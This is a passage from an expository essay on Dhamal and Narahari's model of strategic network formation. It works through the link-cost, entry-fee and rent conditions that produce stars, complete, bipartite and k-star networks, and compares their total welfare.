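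Dhamal and Narahari describe the fee as time or effort, since a newcomer has to work harder to make first contact with an important or well-connected person. To keep the analysis simple, they make the fee proportional to the contact's number of links. Nobody receives the fee in the utility function, which fits effort better than payment. If the fee is effort, c0 is a property of the organisation that the designer has to measure. But when Dhamal and Narahari study disturbances, they let the network's owner restore c0 to its intended range, which assumes that the owner controls it.

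An administrator who does charge a price needs to know only whom the newcomer joins through and how many links that person has. If c0 is an effort, the designer can still change the newcomer's choice by offsetting part of it, for example by arranging an introduction to the centre. Suppose the natural effort is c0 = 0.2 and the company wants a star. The fourth employee would be 0.072 better off joining at an end of the line than at the centre, so any help worth more than that is enough. The required help grows by 0.072 with each arrival and reaches 0.648 for the twelfth. The nine amounts total 3.24, about 4% of the 83.6 that the finished star is worth to its members before entry costs.

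## When does a star or a complete network form?

A star needs a link cost in a middle range and a low entry fee. A complete network needs a very low link cost but tolerates a much higher fee. Dhamal and Narahari prove that if nodes join one at a time, starting from a single node, the network is a star every time it settles, provided that

b1 − b2 + γb2 ≤ c < b1 and c0 < (1 − γ)(b2 − b3)

In the running example with a rent share γ of 0.1, the link cost c must be at least 0.224 and below 0.8, and the entry factor c0 must be below 0.1152.

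### Deriving the star conditions

When a newcomer arrives at a star of n − 1 nodes, the centre has n − 2 links and each leaf has one.

The second node to arrive pays no fee and has only one node to reach, so it gains b1 − c from entering and enters only if c < b1. The first node gains the same amount, so it accepts.

A later newcomer that joins the centre also reaches n − 2 leaves at distance two. Each is worth (1 − γ)b2 after rent, and the fee is (n − 2)c0, so the newcomer gets

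b1 − c + (n − 2)[(1 − γ)b2 − c0]

If c0 is at most (1 − γ)b2, the bracket is not negative, and a new node gains by entering a star of any size as long as c is below b1. If c0 were higher, each extra leaf would make entry less attractive, and a large enough star would stop growing. Dhamal and Narahari rule out this case because a network's owner usually does not know how many nodes will eventually join.

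The newcomer must also prefer the centre to a leaf. Through a leaf, it would have the centre at distance two and the other n − 3 leaves at distance three, and would pay for only one existing link:

b1 − c + (1 − γ)b2 + (n − 3)(1 − γ)b3 − c0

Subtracting this from the value of joining the centre leaves

(n − 3)[(1 − γ)(b2 − b3) − c0]

From the fourth node onward, this is positive at any network size if c0 < (1 − γ)(b2 − b3). The third node has no such choice, because the first two are in identical positions. This limit on c0 is stricter than (1 − γ)b2, so it also ensures that the previous requirement is met.

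A newcomer can link to the centre only if the centre agrees. The link brings the centre b1 − c directly and creates n − 2 new pairs of leaves, and the centre earns 2γb2 in rent from each pair. Its total gain is b1 − c + 2(n − 2)γb2, which is positive whenever c is below b1, so it agrees. It would lose the same amount by cutting off a leaf, so it keeps all its links. A leaf also keeps its only link, because cutting it would forfeit everything the leaf gets from the network, which is positive.

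The last possible move is a link between two leaves. Each would get b1 − c from the link instead of the (1 − γ)b2 it already gets from the other leaf through the centre. They stay unlinked if b1 − c ≤ (1 − γ)b2, or equivalently c ≥ b1 − b2 + γb2. Equality is enough because indifferent leaves don't form a link.

The table shows what each requirement demands when γ = 0.1, and at what size it is strictest.

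| Requirement | Limit | Size at which it is strictest |
|---|---|---|
| The second node enters and the first accepts | c below 0.8 | 2 nodes |
| A later newcomer gains by joining the centre | c below 1.376 − c0 | 3 nodes |
| The centre accepts a later newcomer and keeps the link | c at most 0.928 | 3 nodes |
| A leaf keeps its link once there are other leaves | c at most 1.376 | 3 nodes |
| Two leaves do not link | c at least 0.224 | The same from 3 nodes on |
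| A newcomer prefers the centre to a leaf | c0 below 0.1152 | The same from 4 nodes on |

Only the first row and the last two affect the final result. The upper limit on c comes entirely from the second node, which has to pay for a link when the first node is the only one it can reach.

Suppose the company of twelve has c = 0.3, c0 = 0.1 and γ = 0.1. Joining the centre gives the twelfth employee 5.26 after the fee, while joining a leaf gives 5.12. The centre gains 1.78 by accepting. If two leaves linked, each would lose 0.076, so the star stays as it is.

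### Higher rents leave less room

The range for c is (1 − γ)b2 wide, and the limit on c0 is also proportional to 1 − γ, so both shrink as the rent share γ grows.

| Rent share γ | Link cost c | Entry factor c0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 to 0.8 | Below 0.128 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 to 0.8 | Below 0.1152 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 to 0.8 | Below 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 to 0.8 | Below 0.064 |

The lower limit on c rises because two leaves would save more rent by linking, so a link has to cost more to keep them apart. The limit on c0 falls because a newcomer keeps only a share 1 − γ of what it gains from being two steps rather than three from the leaves, so it is willing to pay less to join the centre.

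Rents do not raise the upper limit, because when the second node arrives there is nobody to collect rent from. The centre does not need them either, since it already gains from each leaf at any c below b1. A designer might want to pay the centre for fairness, but within this process the payment only makes the star harder to obtain.

At c = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the first four nodes end up in a circle rather than a star or a complete network. The first three form a triangle, because a link between the two leaves brings each of them 0.6 instead of 0.576. A fourth node, D, joins one of the three, say A, and soon links to a second, B. D can now reach C by two routes and no longer pays rent to reach it. A link between C and D would bring each of them 0.6 instead of 0.64, so they do not form it. A and B are in the same position, since they can reach each other through either C or D. One of them cuts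 their link, which leaves the circle. The fee cannot prevent this, because all three members of the triangle have the same number of links when D arrives.

### Stars outside these limits

Dhamal and Narahari's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a star can still form when they are not met, but whether it does may depend on luck or outside help.

With γ = 0.1, c = 0.25 and c0 = 0.12, which is just above the limit, the outcome depends on chance. The fourth node, D, now enters through a leaf, A, and the network becomes the line D–A–B–C. If an end node moves first, it links to the other end and closes the circle. If B moves first, it links to D so that it no longer has to share with A the rent for connecting C and D. Either A or D then gains 0.026 by cutting the link between them, which leaves a star around B. Similarly, a star forms around A if A moves first. All four nodes are equally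 likely to move first, so a star forms half of the time.

That does not help a designer who wants certainty, and with four nodes no fee above the limit provides it. If D still enters, it always does so through an end of the line. If an end node then moves first, it either closes the circle or, when links are expensive, leaves the line as it is.

Outside help can raise the upper limit on c. With γ = 0.1 and c = 0.9, the second node would normally stay out. If the designer pays the first two nodes to stay linked until a third has joined, the middle node then collects 0.128 in rent for connecting the other two. This is more than the 0.1 it loses on each link, so it keeps both links. Each further leaf brings it more rent than the last, and the star grows without more help. This works only with rents, because without them a centre never keeps leaves when c is above 0.8.

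### Limiting the distance between nodes

Sometimes a designer cares less about the exact shape than about how many steps news has to travel. The largest distance between any two nodes is the network's diameter. Dhamal and Narahari show that it is at most d if

c < b1 − b(d+1) and c0 ≤ (1 − γ)b2

where b(d+1) is the benefit from a node at distance d + 1. The fee condition makes sure that newcomers enter. Whichever node they contact, each of its neighbours is worth at least (1 − γ)b2 to them and adds only c0 to the fee.

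Suppose two nodes, A and B, are more than d steps apart. Each gets at most b(d+1) from the other. A direct link would replace this with b1 − c, which is larger, and would not lengthen their paths to anyone else. Neither node would lose rents. If A lies on every path between two other nodes, it still does after the link is added, because any new path must use the link and so pass through A. The same holds for B. Both nodes therefore gain from the link, and the network cannot settle while any such pair exists.

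| Largest distance allowed | Link cost c |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.16 |
| 2 | Below 0.288 |
| 3 | Below 0.3904 |

The bound does not determine which network of that diameter will form. At c = 0.2 without rents, both the star and the circle of four satisfy it. The bound can also be well above the actual largest distance between nodes. At c = 0.5, it guarantees only that no two nodes are more than five steps apart, but a low entry fee at the same cost produces a star, where the largest distance is two.

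The argument for distances of two or more also has a gap. It shows that a network with a larger diameter cannot be stable, but it does not rule out the cycles described in *The Evolution of Social and Economic Networks*. The bound therefore applies if the network settles, but the argument does not prove that it will.

Jackson and Wolinsky found an earlier bound that does not depend on the link cost. If agents get nothing from anyone more than D steps away, no two connected nodes in a stable network are more than 2D − 1 steps apart. Suppose i and j were further apart than that, and let m be j's neighbour on a shortest path between them. Since m keeps its link to j, the link must be worth its cost to m. Everyone m benefits from through j is currently out of i's reach, so i would gain as much from a link to j, plus the benefit of reaching m. By the same reasoning with i and j swapped, j would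 want the link too.

If people benefit only from their contacts and their contacts' contacts, D is 2 and Jackson and Wolinsky's bound limits distances to three. Because b3 is zero, Dhamal and Narahari's condition gives a tighter limit of two whenever c is below b1. Jackson and Wolinsky's bound also covers stable networks with c above b1.

### The complete network

Setting d = 1 in the diameter result gives two conditions for a complete network: the link cost c is below b1 − b2, or 0.16, and c0 is at most (1 − γ)b2. With c this low, the process is certain to settle because no node gains by cutting a link. This holds even with rents, since cutting a link cannot make a node essential to anyone.

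The limit on c does not depend on the rent share. A newcomer pays rent at first because its one contact connects it to everybody else, which gives it an extra reason to link to a second member. After that, it has two routes to each remaining member and no longer pays rent. The only gain from each later link is a shorter distance, worth 0.16, and this gain has to cover the link's cost.

The fee also has a different role than in the star. When the twelfth employee arrives, the other eleven have ten links each, so the fee is the same whomever the newcomer contacts. It therefore doesn't influence that choice, though it could still keep the newcomer from joining. The limit of 0.64 without rents prevents this, however large the network becomes.

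A designer who knows the final size can charge more. With c = 0.1, c0 = 0.7 and no rents, the newcomer that brings the network to n nodes gets 0.7 − 0.06(n − 2) on entry. This is positive up to the thirteenth node, so the company of twelve still becomes complete. The fourteenth would get −0.02 and stays out because it is myopic. The thirteen direct links it would soon have, worth 0.7 each, would outweigh its fee of 8.4.

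### Two different guarantees

The star and the complete network are both efficient at the link costs that produce them. The complete network forms from any starting point, but the conditions for a star guarantee one only if the designer has controlled entry from the beginning.

Suppose the company consists of two sections of six, with every link between the sections and none within them. Management sets c = 0.25, c0 = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, which satisfies all the conditions for a star. The network doesn't change, because the two-sided network is stable at this link cost, as it is at 0.2, and the entry fee has no effect on people who have already joined. If management instead lowered c to 0.1, the employees would add the 30 missing links and complete the network. They would also complete it if they started from a star, where 55 links are missing, or if all twelve were hired on the same day with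 no links between them.

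## When do two-sided networks and networks with several centres form?

A balanced bipartite network forms at fairly low link costs if the entry fee is too high for a star. At higher link costs, a moderate fee produces a 2-star. A k-star with three or more centres is stable at every size only at one exact link cost, and the designer has to assemble its core first.

### Two groups of equal size

Dhamal and Narahari prove that nodes joining one at a time, starting from a single node, form a balanced bipartite network if

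γ < (b2 − b3) / (3b2 − b3),

b1 − b2 + γ(3b2 − b3) < c < b1 − b3, and

(1 − γ)(b2 − b3) < c0 ≤ (1 − γ)b2

In the running example, the rent share γ must be below 0.091. With γ = 0.05, the link cost c must lie between 0.2304 and 0.288, and the entry factor c0 must be above 0.1216 and at most 0.608.

Suppose that c = 0.25, c0 = 0.3 and γ = 0.05, and that five nodes have already formed two groups. A, B and C each have links to D and E, and there are no other links. A sixth node, F, arrives and joins A. The table shows what happens next.

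| Step | F's utility, not counting the fee | Gain to the other node |
|---|---|---|
| F joins A | 2.739 | 0.780 |
| F and B link | 2.892 | 0.064 |
| F and C link | 2.930 | 0.038 |

After linking to A, F would most like a link to D or E. A link to D would bring F 0.281, against 0.153 for a link to B. But D refuses, because reaching F through A is already worth 0.608 to D after rent, and a direct link would be worth only 0.55. E refuses for the same reason. B and C are three steps from F and get only 0.486 from it, so they accept. B or C proposes the link instead if it moves before F. F may link to C before B, but it always ends up linked to A, B and C, and the network then has two groups of three.

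The upper limit on c comes from F's last link. Before forming that link, F already reaches C in three steps without paying rent, so a direct link to C adds b1 − b3 = 0.288 before costs. If c were above this limit, F would stop at two links.

The lower limit ensures that nodes in F's own group refuse to link to F. For D and E, any c above 0.192 is enough. The stricter limit of 0.2304 comes from an earlier stage, when a fourth node joins one end of a line of three. The middle node of that line connects the newcomer to the far end, but shares the rent with the node between it and the newcomer. If it linked to the newcomer directly, it would collect the whole rent on a shorter path. The link cost must outweigh this gain.

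This early stage is also why the rent share has to be so small. Once a balanced bipartite network has four or more nodes, every pair has at least two routes and nobody pays rent. The company's two sections of six can therefore last at γ = 0.1, even though the conditions do not guarantee that such a network would grow from a single node at that rent share.

### How a high fee keeps the groups equal

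In a complete bipartite network, each node links to every member of the other group. Members of the larger group therefore have fewer links, and it costs less to enter through them.

When F arrives, A has two links and D has three. If F enters through D, it gets three nodes at distance two and one at distance three. If it enters through A, it gets two at each distance. Entering through D therefore brings an extra benefit of (1 − γ)(b2 − b3) = 0.1216, but the fee is 0.3 higher. After the fee, F gets 2.139 through A and 1.960 through D, so it enters through A. It then links to the rest of A's group and joins the smaller group. When the groups are equal in size, every member has the same number of links and the newcomer may join either side.

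If the entry factor fell below 0.1216 just before F arrived, F would enter through D and then link to E. The group of three would grow to four while the other stayed at two. If the entry factor were that low from the beginning, every new arrival would join the larger group, and the network would become a star. This is the most unequal complete bipartite network, with one node on one side and all the rest on the other.

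Without rents, Dhamal and Narahari obtain the balanced bipartite network when the link cost c is between b1 − b2 and b1 − b3. The star is also stable in this range, as König, Battiston and Schweitzer (2007) noted for four nodes in *Modeling Evolving Innovation Networks*, so which network forms depends on the entry fee as well as the link cost.

A high fee also favours two-sided networks in *Payment Networks as Creation Games* (2019), where nodes open channels through which they pay each other. Under a suitable constant fee, stars with one or two centres can be Nash equilibria. If the fee is high, outer nodes save money by opening channels to other outer nodes, which leads to a complete bipartite network. The two groups in these equilibria can differ in size, whereas in Dhamal and Narahari's model the fee depends on the contact's number of links, which keeps the groups equal.

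### Two centres

Whether four nodes form a circle or a 2-star depends on the link cost c. With no rents and c0 = 0.2, the fourth node joins one end of a line of three. If c is below 0.288, the two end nodes of the new line then link to each other and complete the circle. Otherwise the network stays a line, which is a 2-star with one leaf per centre.

The fifth node can join one of the two centres or one of the two leaves. It gets b1 − c + 2b2 + b3 − 2c0 by joining a centre and b1 − c + b2 + b3 + b4 − c0 by joining a leaf. Joining a centre is better if c0 is below b2 − b4, which is 0.2304.

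From then on, the fee keeps the leaves evenly divided. If one centre has an extra leaf, a newcomer who joins that centre gains 0.128 in benefits but pays 0.2 more in fees. It therefore joins the other centre. Without rents, the 2-star forms at any number of nodes if

b1 − b3 ≤ c < b1 and b2 − b3 < c0 < b2 − b4

In the running example, c must be at least 0.288 and below 0.8, and c0 must be between 0.128 and 0.2304.

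With rents, the guarantee depends on size, because a centre with more leaves gains more from linking to the other centre's leaves. Suppose a centre has m leaves and considers a link to a leaf of the other centre. Its own leaves already reach that leaf in three steps, and the two centres share the rent, so the centre earns γb3 from each of these m pairs. The new link would shorten the path to two steps and make the centre the only essential node on it, so the centre would earn 2γb2 from each pair. Its total rent would rise by mγ(2b2 − b3), while the cost of the link does not depend on m. With any positive rent share, a centre with enough leaves will therefore want the link.

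At γ = 0.1, c = 0.5 and c0 = 0.15, for example, the 2-star grows as intended up to eight nodes. When the ninth joins, one centre has four leaves. That centre now gains 0.031 by linking to a leaf of the other centre, and the leaf gains 0.185, so they link and the network is no longer a 2-star.

The designer therefore needs to know the maximum number of nodes. Call this σ, and let M be the largest number of leaves that a centre can then have, which is σ/2 − 1, rounded up. With λ = M(2b2 − b3), Dhamal and Narahari give two sets of conditions:

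- If γ < (b2 − b3)/(λ − b3), the link cost must satisfy b1 − b3 + γ(b2 + b3) ≤ c < b1.
- If (b2 − b3)/(λ − b3) ≤ γ < b2/(λ + b2), it must satisfy b1 − b2 + γ(b2 + λ) < c < b1.

In both cases, γ must also be below b3/(b2 + b3), and c0 must lie between (1 − γ)(b2 − b3) and (1 − γ)(b2 − b4). The main danger is that leaves of different centres will link to each other when rents are low, or that a centre will link to the other centre's leaves when rents are higher.

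| Maximum number of nodes | Most leaves per centre | γ must be below | Lower limit on c if γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0.143 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.017 | 0.543 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 0.0017 | No suitable c |

A designer who does not know how many nodes will join can rely on these conditions only if there are no rents. This is a drawback because the 2-star is meant for large networks.

### Why three or more centres need an exact link cost

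For three or more centres, even the absence of rents is not enough. Dhamal and Narahari prove that, for a given k of at least 3, the k-stars of all sizes can be pairwise stable only if

γ = 0 and c = b1 − b3

The proof compares a centre's incentive to cut a link with two leaves' incentive to add one. We consider the smallest k-star, in which each centre has one leaf, and first assume that there are no rents.

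If a centre cuts its link to another centre, a third centre still connects the two, so the other centre is two steps away instead of one, and its leaf is three steps away instead of two. The first centre loses (b1 − b2) + (b2 − b3) = b1 − b3 in benefits and saves c, so it keeps the link only if c is at most b1 − b3.

Two leaves of different centres are three steps apart. If they linked, each would get b1 from the other instead of b3. The link would not bring either closer to anyone else, since each already reaches the other's centre in two steps. They therefore stay unlinked only if c is at least b1 − b3. The only cost that satisfies both requirements is b1 − b3 itself, or 0.288.

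Rents make the two requirements incompatible. A leaf that links to a leaf of another centre stops paying rent to reach it. It also gets a second route to each of the k − 1 other centres and stops paying rent on those too. The leaves therefore stay unlinked only if

c ≥ b1 − b3 + γ[(k − 1)b2 + b3]

Rents also give a centre more reason to keep its links to other centres, but the effect is weaker. With four or more centres, such a link survives only if c ≤ b1 − b3 + γ(b2 − b4). With three, the limit is b1 − b3 + γ(2b2 + b3 − ⅔b4). Both limits are below what the leaves require whenever γ is positive. The table shows the gap for γ = 0.05.

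| Number of centres | Leaves stay unlinked if c is at least | Centres stay linked if c is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.378 | 0.364 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.442 | 0.300 |

A 2-star avoids this problem because it has no third centre to provide an indirect path. If one centre cuts the link between them, it loses its connection to the other centre and to all of that centre's leaves, so both centres keep the link at any c below b1.

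### Starting from a prepared core

Even at the exact cost, a k-star with three or more centres cannot grow from a single node. With γ = 0 and c = 0.288, the nodes form a star if c0 is below 0.128 and a 2-star if c0 is between 0.128 and 0.2304. If c0 is between 0.2304 and 0.64, the fifth node joins an end of the line of four, and the two ends of the resulting line then link to form a ring.

In the 2012 preprint, Dhamal and Narahari also ask whether myopic agents could reach a k-star under other rules about who moves when, if they only ever add links and add them one at a time. They consider three ways in which the links between the centres could form:

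- All the centres could link to each other before any leaves arrive. This fails because the third node gains only 0.16 from completing a triangle, which is less than the link costs.
- A centre could link to another that has no leaves yet. It refuses for the same reason, since it already reaches that node through a shared neighbour.
- Two centres could link after both have leaves. Until then, their leaves are four steps apart, and a link between two such leaves adds at least b1 − b4 = 0.3904 to each, so the leaves want to link to each other.

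Dhamal and Narahari therefore start the process from a base graph that the designer arranges in advance, the smallest k-star, which has 2k nodes. If γ = 0, c = b1 − b3, and c0 is between b2 − b3 and b2 − b4, the network then remains a k-star at every later size.

For a 3-star, the base graph has six nodes. With c = 0.288 and c0 = 0.2, the seventh node gets 2.856 by joining a centre and 2.795 by joining a leaf, so it joins a centre. The eighth node prefers a centre that still has only one leaf, because a centre with two would bring it 0.128 more in benefits but cost 0.2 more in fees. The ninth joins the last centre with one leaf, so each centre then has two leaves.

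With the same link cost and entry factor, the network a company forms depends on the one it starts with. A company that grows from one employee to twelve forms a 2-star with five leaves per centre. If it starts from a base graph of six employees, it reaches twelve as a 3-star with three leaves per centre, and if it starts from a base graph of eight, as a 4-star with two leaves per centre. Each starting network leads to only one outcome, but a designer who takes over an existing organisation cannot predict that outcome from the costs and fees alone.

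A base graph can also help with other shapes. For the balanced bipartite network, rents are limited to a small share by the stage at which the fourth node arrives. Starting from a circle of four nodes skips this stage. The lower limit on c falls to b1 − b2 + γb2, and the rent share γ can be anything below 0.2. At γ = 0.1, the two-sided network forms for any c between 0.224 and 0.288, with c0 above 0.1152 and at most 0.576.

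### The shapes by link cost and entry fee

The table combines the results for the running example without rents. Unless it mentions a base graph, the process starts from a single node.

| Link cost c | c0 below 0.128 | c0 between 0.128 and 0.2304 | c0 between 0.2304 and 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | Complete network | Complete network | Complete network |
| Between 0.16 and 0.288 | Star | Balanced bipartite network | Balanced bipartite network |
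| Exactly 0.288 | Star | 2-star, or a k-star from its base graph | None of these shapes: five nodes form a ring |
| Between 0.288 and 0.8 | Star | 2-star | None of these shapes: five nodes form a ring or a line |
| 0.8 or more | No second node joins | No second node joins | No second node joins |

The fee does not affect the network's shape when link costs are very low. At higher link costs, a low fee always leads to a star. A designer who wants a balanced bipartite network can choose c0 from a wide range but must keep c within a band 0.128 wide. For a 2-star, c can vary by 0.512, but c0 must stay within a band about 0.1 wide.

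### What is an exact link cost worth?

An exact condition such as c = 0.288 is of little use to an organisation. The cost of a contact is largely time and effort, and management would have to match it exactly to the difference between two benefits, which it also has to estimate. In a k-star with one leaf per centre, a centre gains 0.012 by cutting a link to another centre if c is 0.30. If c is 0.28, two leaves of different centres gain 0.008 each by linking. At 0.288, the centres and leaves are indifferent to these changes, and the network lasts only because indifferent agents do nothing.

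But the cost has to be exact only because it must work for k-stars of every size, including the smallest. If each centre has m leaves and there are no rents, a centre that cuts its link to another centre loses b1 − b2 + m(b2 − b3), which is 0.416 with two leaves per centre and 0.544 with three. The lower limit, set by the leaves, is still 0.288. A designer who starts with two leaves per centre can therefore choose any c between 0.288 and 0.416. This agrees with Dhamal and Narahari's simulations, in which a cost slightly too high disrupted only k-stars of 2k to 3k − 1 nodes, where at least one centre has a single leaf.

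The larger base graph has 3k nodes. For a 3-star in the company of twelve, management would have to arrange the contacts of nine employees, and only the last three could choose for themselves. In an organisation of several hundred, arranging contacts for nine would be a small intervention in return for a workable range. If the organisation had no size limit, the rent share would still have to be zero, because otherwise a centre with enough leaves would link to the leaves of other centres, as in the 2-star.

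With two or more leaves per centre, it is also safer to set the cost slightly too high than slightly too low. At 0.35 the designer has some margin for error in both directions, while any cost below 0.288 makes leaves link. *Optimal Network Design under Node Failures* finds a similar imbalance for a planner who misjudges how likely nodes are to survive. In a thirty-node example, a planner who expects a survival probability of 0.9 builds all 435 possible links. If the true probability is 0.3, the result is worse than building nothing. A planner who makes the opposite mistake builds 81 links and loses about 31% of the attainable welfare.

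A network can be stable over a range of costs even when a theorem proves stability only at one exact cost. In *Topologies and Price of Stability of Complex Strategic Networks with Localized Payoffs*, Vallam, Subramanian and colleagues (2012) study agents whose payoffs depend only on their direct neighbours and on whether those neighbours are linked to each other. For networks of three or more equal groups, with every link between groups and none within them, they prove stability when the cost c equals the direct benefit δ. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With three groups of four and δ = 0.8, the network is stable under their payoff formula at any c within about 0.27 of δ. For the k-star, by contrast, Dhamal and Narahari prove that the exact cost is necessary for stability at every size.

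A designer could also accept a network that is close to a k-star, an option Dhamal and Narahari suggest for further work. If the purpose is to avoid routing all information through one person, a few extra links between leaves may do little harm. But the conditions for a k-star do not show how many such links would form if the cost were slightly wrong, or whether their number would stay small as the network grew.

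## How much total welfare does the target network give up?

A star or a complete network gives up no welfare, because each is efficient at the link costs that produce it. The other target networks have lower total welfare than the star. In the running example, the loss is up to 10% of the star's welfare for a large balanced bipartite network and between 10% and 20% for a large k-star. If benefits fall faster with distance, the loss can reach half or more.

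### Why the star has the largest total

Jackson and Wolinsky found the efficient networks by adding up what each pair of nodes contributes to total welfare. A linked pair contributes 2(b1 − c). An unlinked pair is at least two steps apart, so it contributes at most 2b2. When c is below b1 − b2, a linked pair contributes more than an unlinked one, so the complete network is efficient.

When c is above b1 − b2, a pair adds more at two steps than at one, so an efficient network has few links but keeps distances short. Consider a connected group of m nodes with k links. The other m(m − 1)/2 − k pairs have no link, so the group's total is at most

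2k(b1 − c) + [m(m − 1) − 2k]b2

Each additional link lowers this limit by 2[c − (b1 − b2)]. A connected group needs at least m − 1 links, so the limit is highest at exactly that number. A star reaches it, because it has m − 1 links and all its leaves are two steps from each other. Any other connected network with m − 1 links has at least one pair three or more steps apart. The best total for the group is therefore that of a star:

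(m − 1)[2(b1 − c) + (m − 2)b2]

The bracket grows with m, so if two separate stars both have totals of zero or more, a single star with all their nodes has a larger total than the two combined. The largest total therefore comes from either one star with all n nodes or no links at all. The star is better when c is below b1 + (n − 2)b2/2.

The table gives the totals for the company of twelve.

| Link cost c | Complete network | Balanced bipartite network | Star | 2-star |
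|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.4 | 88.8 | 85.8 | 79.4 |
| 0.25 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 76.1 |
| 0.5 | 39.6 | 60.0 | 77.0 | 70.6 |
| 1 | −26.4 | 24.0 | 66.0 | 59.6 |

Rents do not change these totals, since they only move utility between nodes.

### Efficient stars that never form

With ten nodes, the star is efficient up to c = 0.8 + 4 × 0.64 = 3.36. But when nodes join one at a time, the second node stays out once c reaches 0.8. At c = 1, a star of ten would have a total welfare of 42.48, with −1.8 for the centre and 4.92 for each leaf, but the entry process forms no links, so total welfare is zero.

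Dhamal and Narahari still count this outcome as efficient, because a single node counts as both a star and a network without links. This is correct if total welfare includes only the nodes that have entered. A designer with ten people waiting to join would also count the 42.48 in welfare that those people miss.

Having everybody present from the start would not help, because the star is not stable when c is above b1. Since no other network with links is efficient, Jackson and Wolinsky conclude that every stable network with links is inefficient at such costs. For example, total welfare in their tetrahedron of sixteen players is about 140, compared with 167 in a star.

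The conflict disappears when link costs are so high that even the star has negative total welfare. *Power in the Heterogeneous Connections Model* (Persitz, 2008) shows that no agent in a stable network has negative utility. Above c = 3.36, ten agents can therefore form only the empty network, which is also efficient at that cost.

### The loss in two-sided networks

In both a star and a balanced bipartite network, every pair of nodes is at most two steps apart, so total welfare differs only because the bipartite network has more links. For the company of twelve, it has 25 more. At c = 0.25, each extra link lowers total welfare by 0.18, for a combined loss of 4.5. With twenty nodes, the 81 extra links reduce total welfare from 239.8 to 225.2, a loss of about 6%.

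In a large network of n nodes, about n²/4 pairs are on opposite sides and add 2(b1 − c) each. Nearly as many are on the same side and add 2b2 each. In a star, almost all of the roughly n²/2 pairs consist of two leaves, which add 2b2. Dividing the first total by the second gives the share of the star's welfare that the bipartite network keeps:

1/2 + (b1 − c)/(2b2)

At c = 0.25, the target network keeps 93% of the maximum total welfare. This share falls from 100% to 90% as c rises from 0.16 to 0.288, the range in which the network forms without rents. It can fall further with other benefit values. Since c must stay below b1 − b3, the network always keeps more than 1/2 + b3/(2b2) of the maximum, which is close to one half if b3 is tiny compared with b2.

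### The loss with several centres

A 2-star has as many links as a star, but leaves of different centres are three steps apart instead of two. The company of twelve has 25 such pairs, and each contributes 0.256 less to total welfare, so the total is 6.4 lower than in a star.

In a large k-star, a fraction 1/k of all pairs are leaves of the same centre, and nearly all the rest are leaves of different centres. Compared with a star, the network keeps

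1/k + (1 − 1/k) · b3/b2

of the total. In the running example this is 90% for two centres, 87% for three and 85% for four, and it approaches 80% as k grows. Smaller networks do slightly better. A 3-star with 21 nodes at c = 0.288 has a total of about 235.8, or 89% of the star's 263.7.

If b3 is negligible, the k-star keeps only 1/k of the star's total welfare. Dhamal and Narahari give this fraction, and one half for bipartite networks, as worst cases, but a designer is unlikely to encounter either. Without rents, the entry factor c0 must lie between b2 − b3 and b2 to produce a bipartite network, and in an even narrower range to produce a k-star. Both ranges shrink to nothing as b3 approaches zero. If b2 is 0.64 and b3 is 0.064, for example, the bipartite network could lose up to 45% of the star's total, but the designer would have to keep c0 between 0.576 and 0.64 to produce it.

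### Should entry fees count?

These totals exclude entry fees. Dhamal and Narahari leave them out because each node pays at most once, so the fees don't matter in the long run. If the fee is a payment, it also isn't lost, since somebody receives it.

The argument is weaker if the fee is effort. A newcomer in this model weighs the entire fee against its utility from the current network, as if the benefits came only once. On the same basis, fees are a large part of the total. With c0 = 0.3, entry fees total 27 in a twenty-node bipartite network and 51.3 in a star of the same size. At c = 0.25, subtracting these fees leaves 198.2 for the bipartite network and 188.5 for the star, which was ahead before the subtraction. The two are equal at c0 = 0.18 for any even number of nodes above two. If the benefits come twice, the star is ahead again at c0 = 0.3.

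Whether to leave the fees out thus depends on how long the network lasts. Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2024), in *Sequential Network Design*, argue more generally that planners should count the welfare a network generates while it is forming. Their planner adds one link per period and maximises a weighted sum of each period's benefits. Dhamal and Narahari's measure corresponds to putting all the weight on the last period. For a star, this omits only the fees and the lower welfare of the network while it is still growing, because a star that grows by one leaf at a time is efficient at every size from three nodes on. A bipartite network with four or more nodes produces less welfare than the star at every stage, including the last.

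### How the centre and the leaves fare

The star's total welfare is large, but the centre and the leaves usually get different amounts. Without rents, each leaf gets (n − 2)[c − (b1 − b2)] more than the centre, which is positive at every cost where the star is the only efficient network. With rents, the centre gets more than each leaf if γ is greater than (c − b1 + b2)/(n · b2). For the company of twelve at c = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.044.

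| Rent share γ | Centre | Each leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.30 | 6.70 | 77 |
| 0.044 | 6.40 | 6.42 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 10.34 | 6.06 | 77 |

The threshold falls as the network grows, because the number of pairs that pay the centre rises roughly with the square of the number of leaves. In a star of 100 agents at the same link cost, a rent share of 1% is enough to give the centre about 92 and each leaf about 62.

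Other models also produce stars with a rich centre. In *Structural holes in social networks* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2005), intermediaries take a share of the surplus from each exchange, and players who form links strategically end up in a star whose centre mediates all transactions. In *Core and periphery in networks* (Hojman and Szeidl, 2008), the centre is better off because the leaves pay for all the links. So the payment rule determines whether the centre is better or worse off than the leaves, and a designer can change that rule without changing total welfare.

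### Why accept a smaller total?

One possible reason is that members may leave. Suppose one of the company's twelve employees, chosen at random, leaves and nobody changes any links. At c = 0.25, the star's expected total is then 62.9, because the total drops to zero if the centre leaves, while the bipartite network's is 65. If everyone stays, the star's total is 4.5 higher. The bipartite network therefore has the higher expected total only if the probability of a departure is above 68%.

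The members' own benefits from spare routes therefore seldom justify the loss. Dhamal and Narahari argue that a network can be desirable for reasons "external to the network", such as the need to verify rumours or deliver urgent messages on time. These may matter greatly to the company without appearing in any employee's utility. At c = 0.5, choosing a 2-star gives up 6.4 out of 77 in total welfare, but the absence of one centre then cuts off five people rather than eleven. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much an interruption would harm the company, measured in the same units as the employees' utilities, which we cannot work out from the model.

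Dhamal and Narahari expect owners of small networks to care little about efficiency because the absolute welfare loss is small. For a bipartite network at c = 0.25, the loss is 0.18 with four nodes, 4.5 with twelve and 14.6 with twenty.

### When the members are unequal

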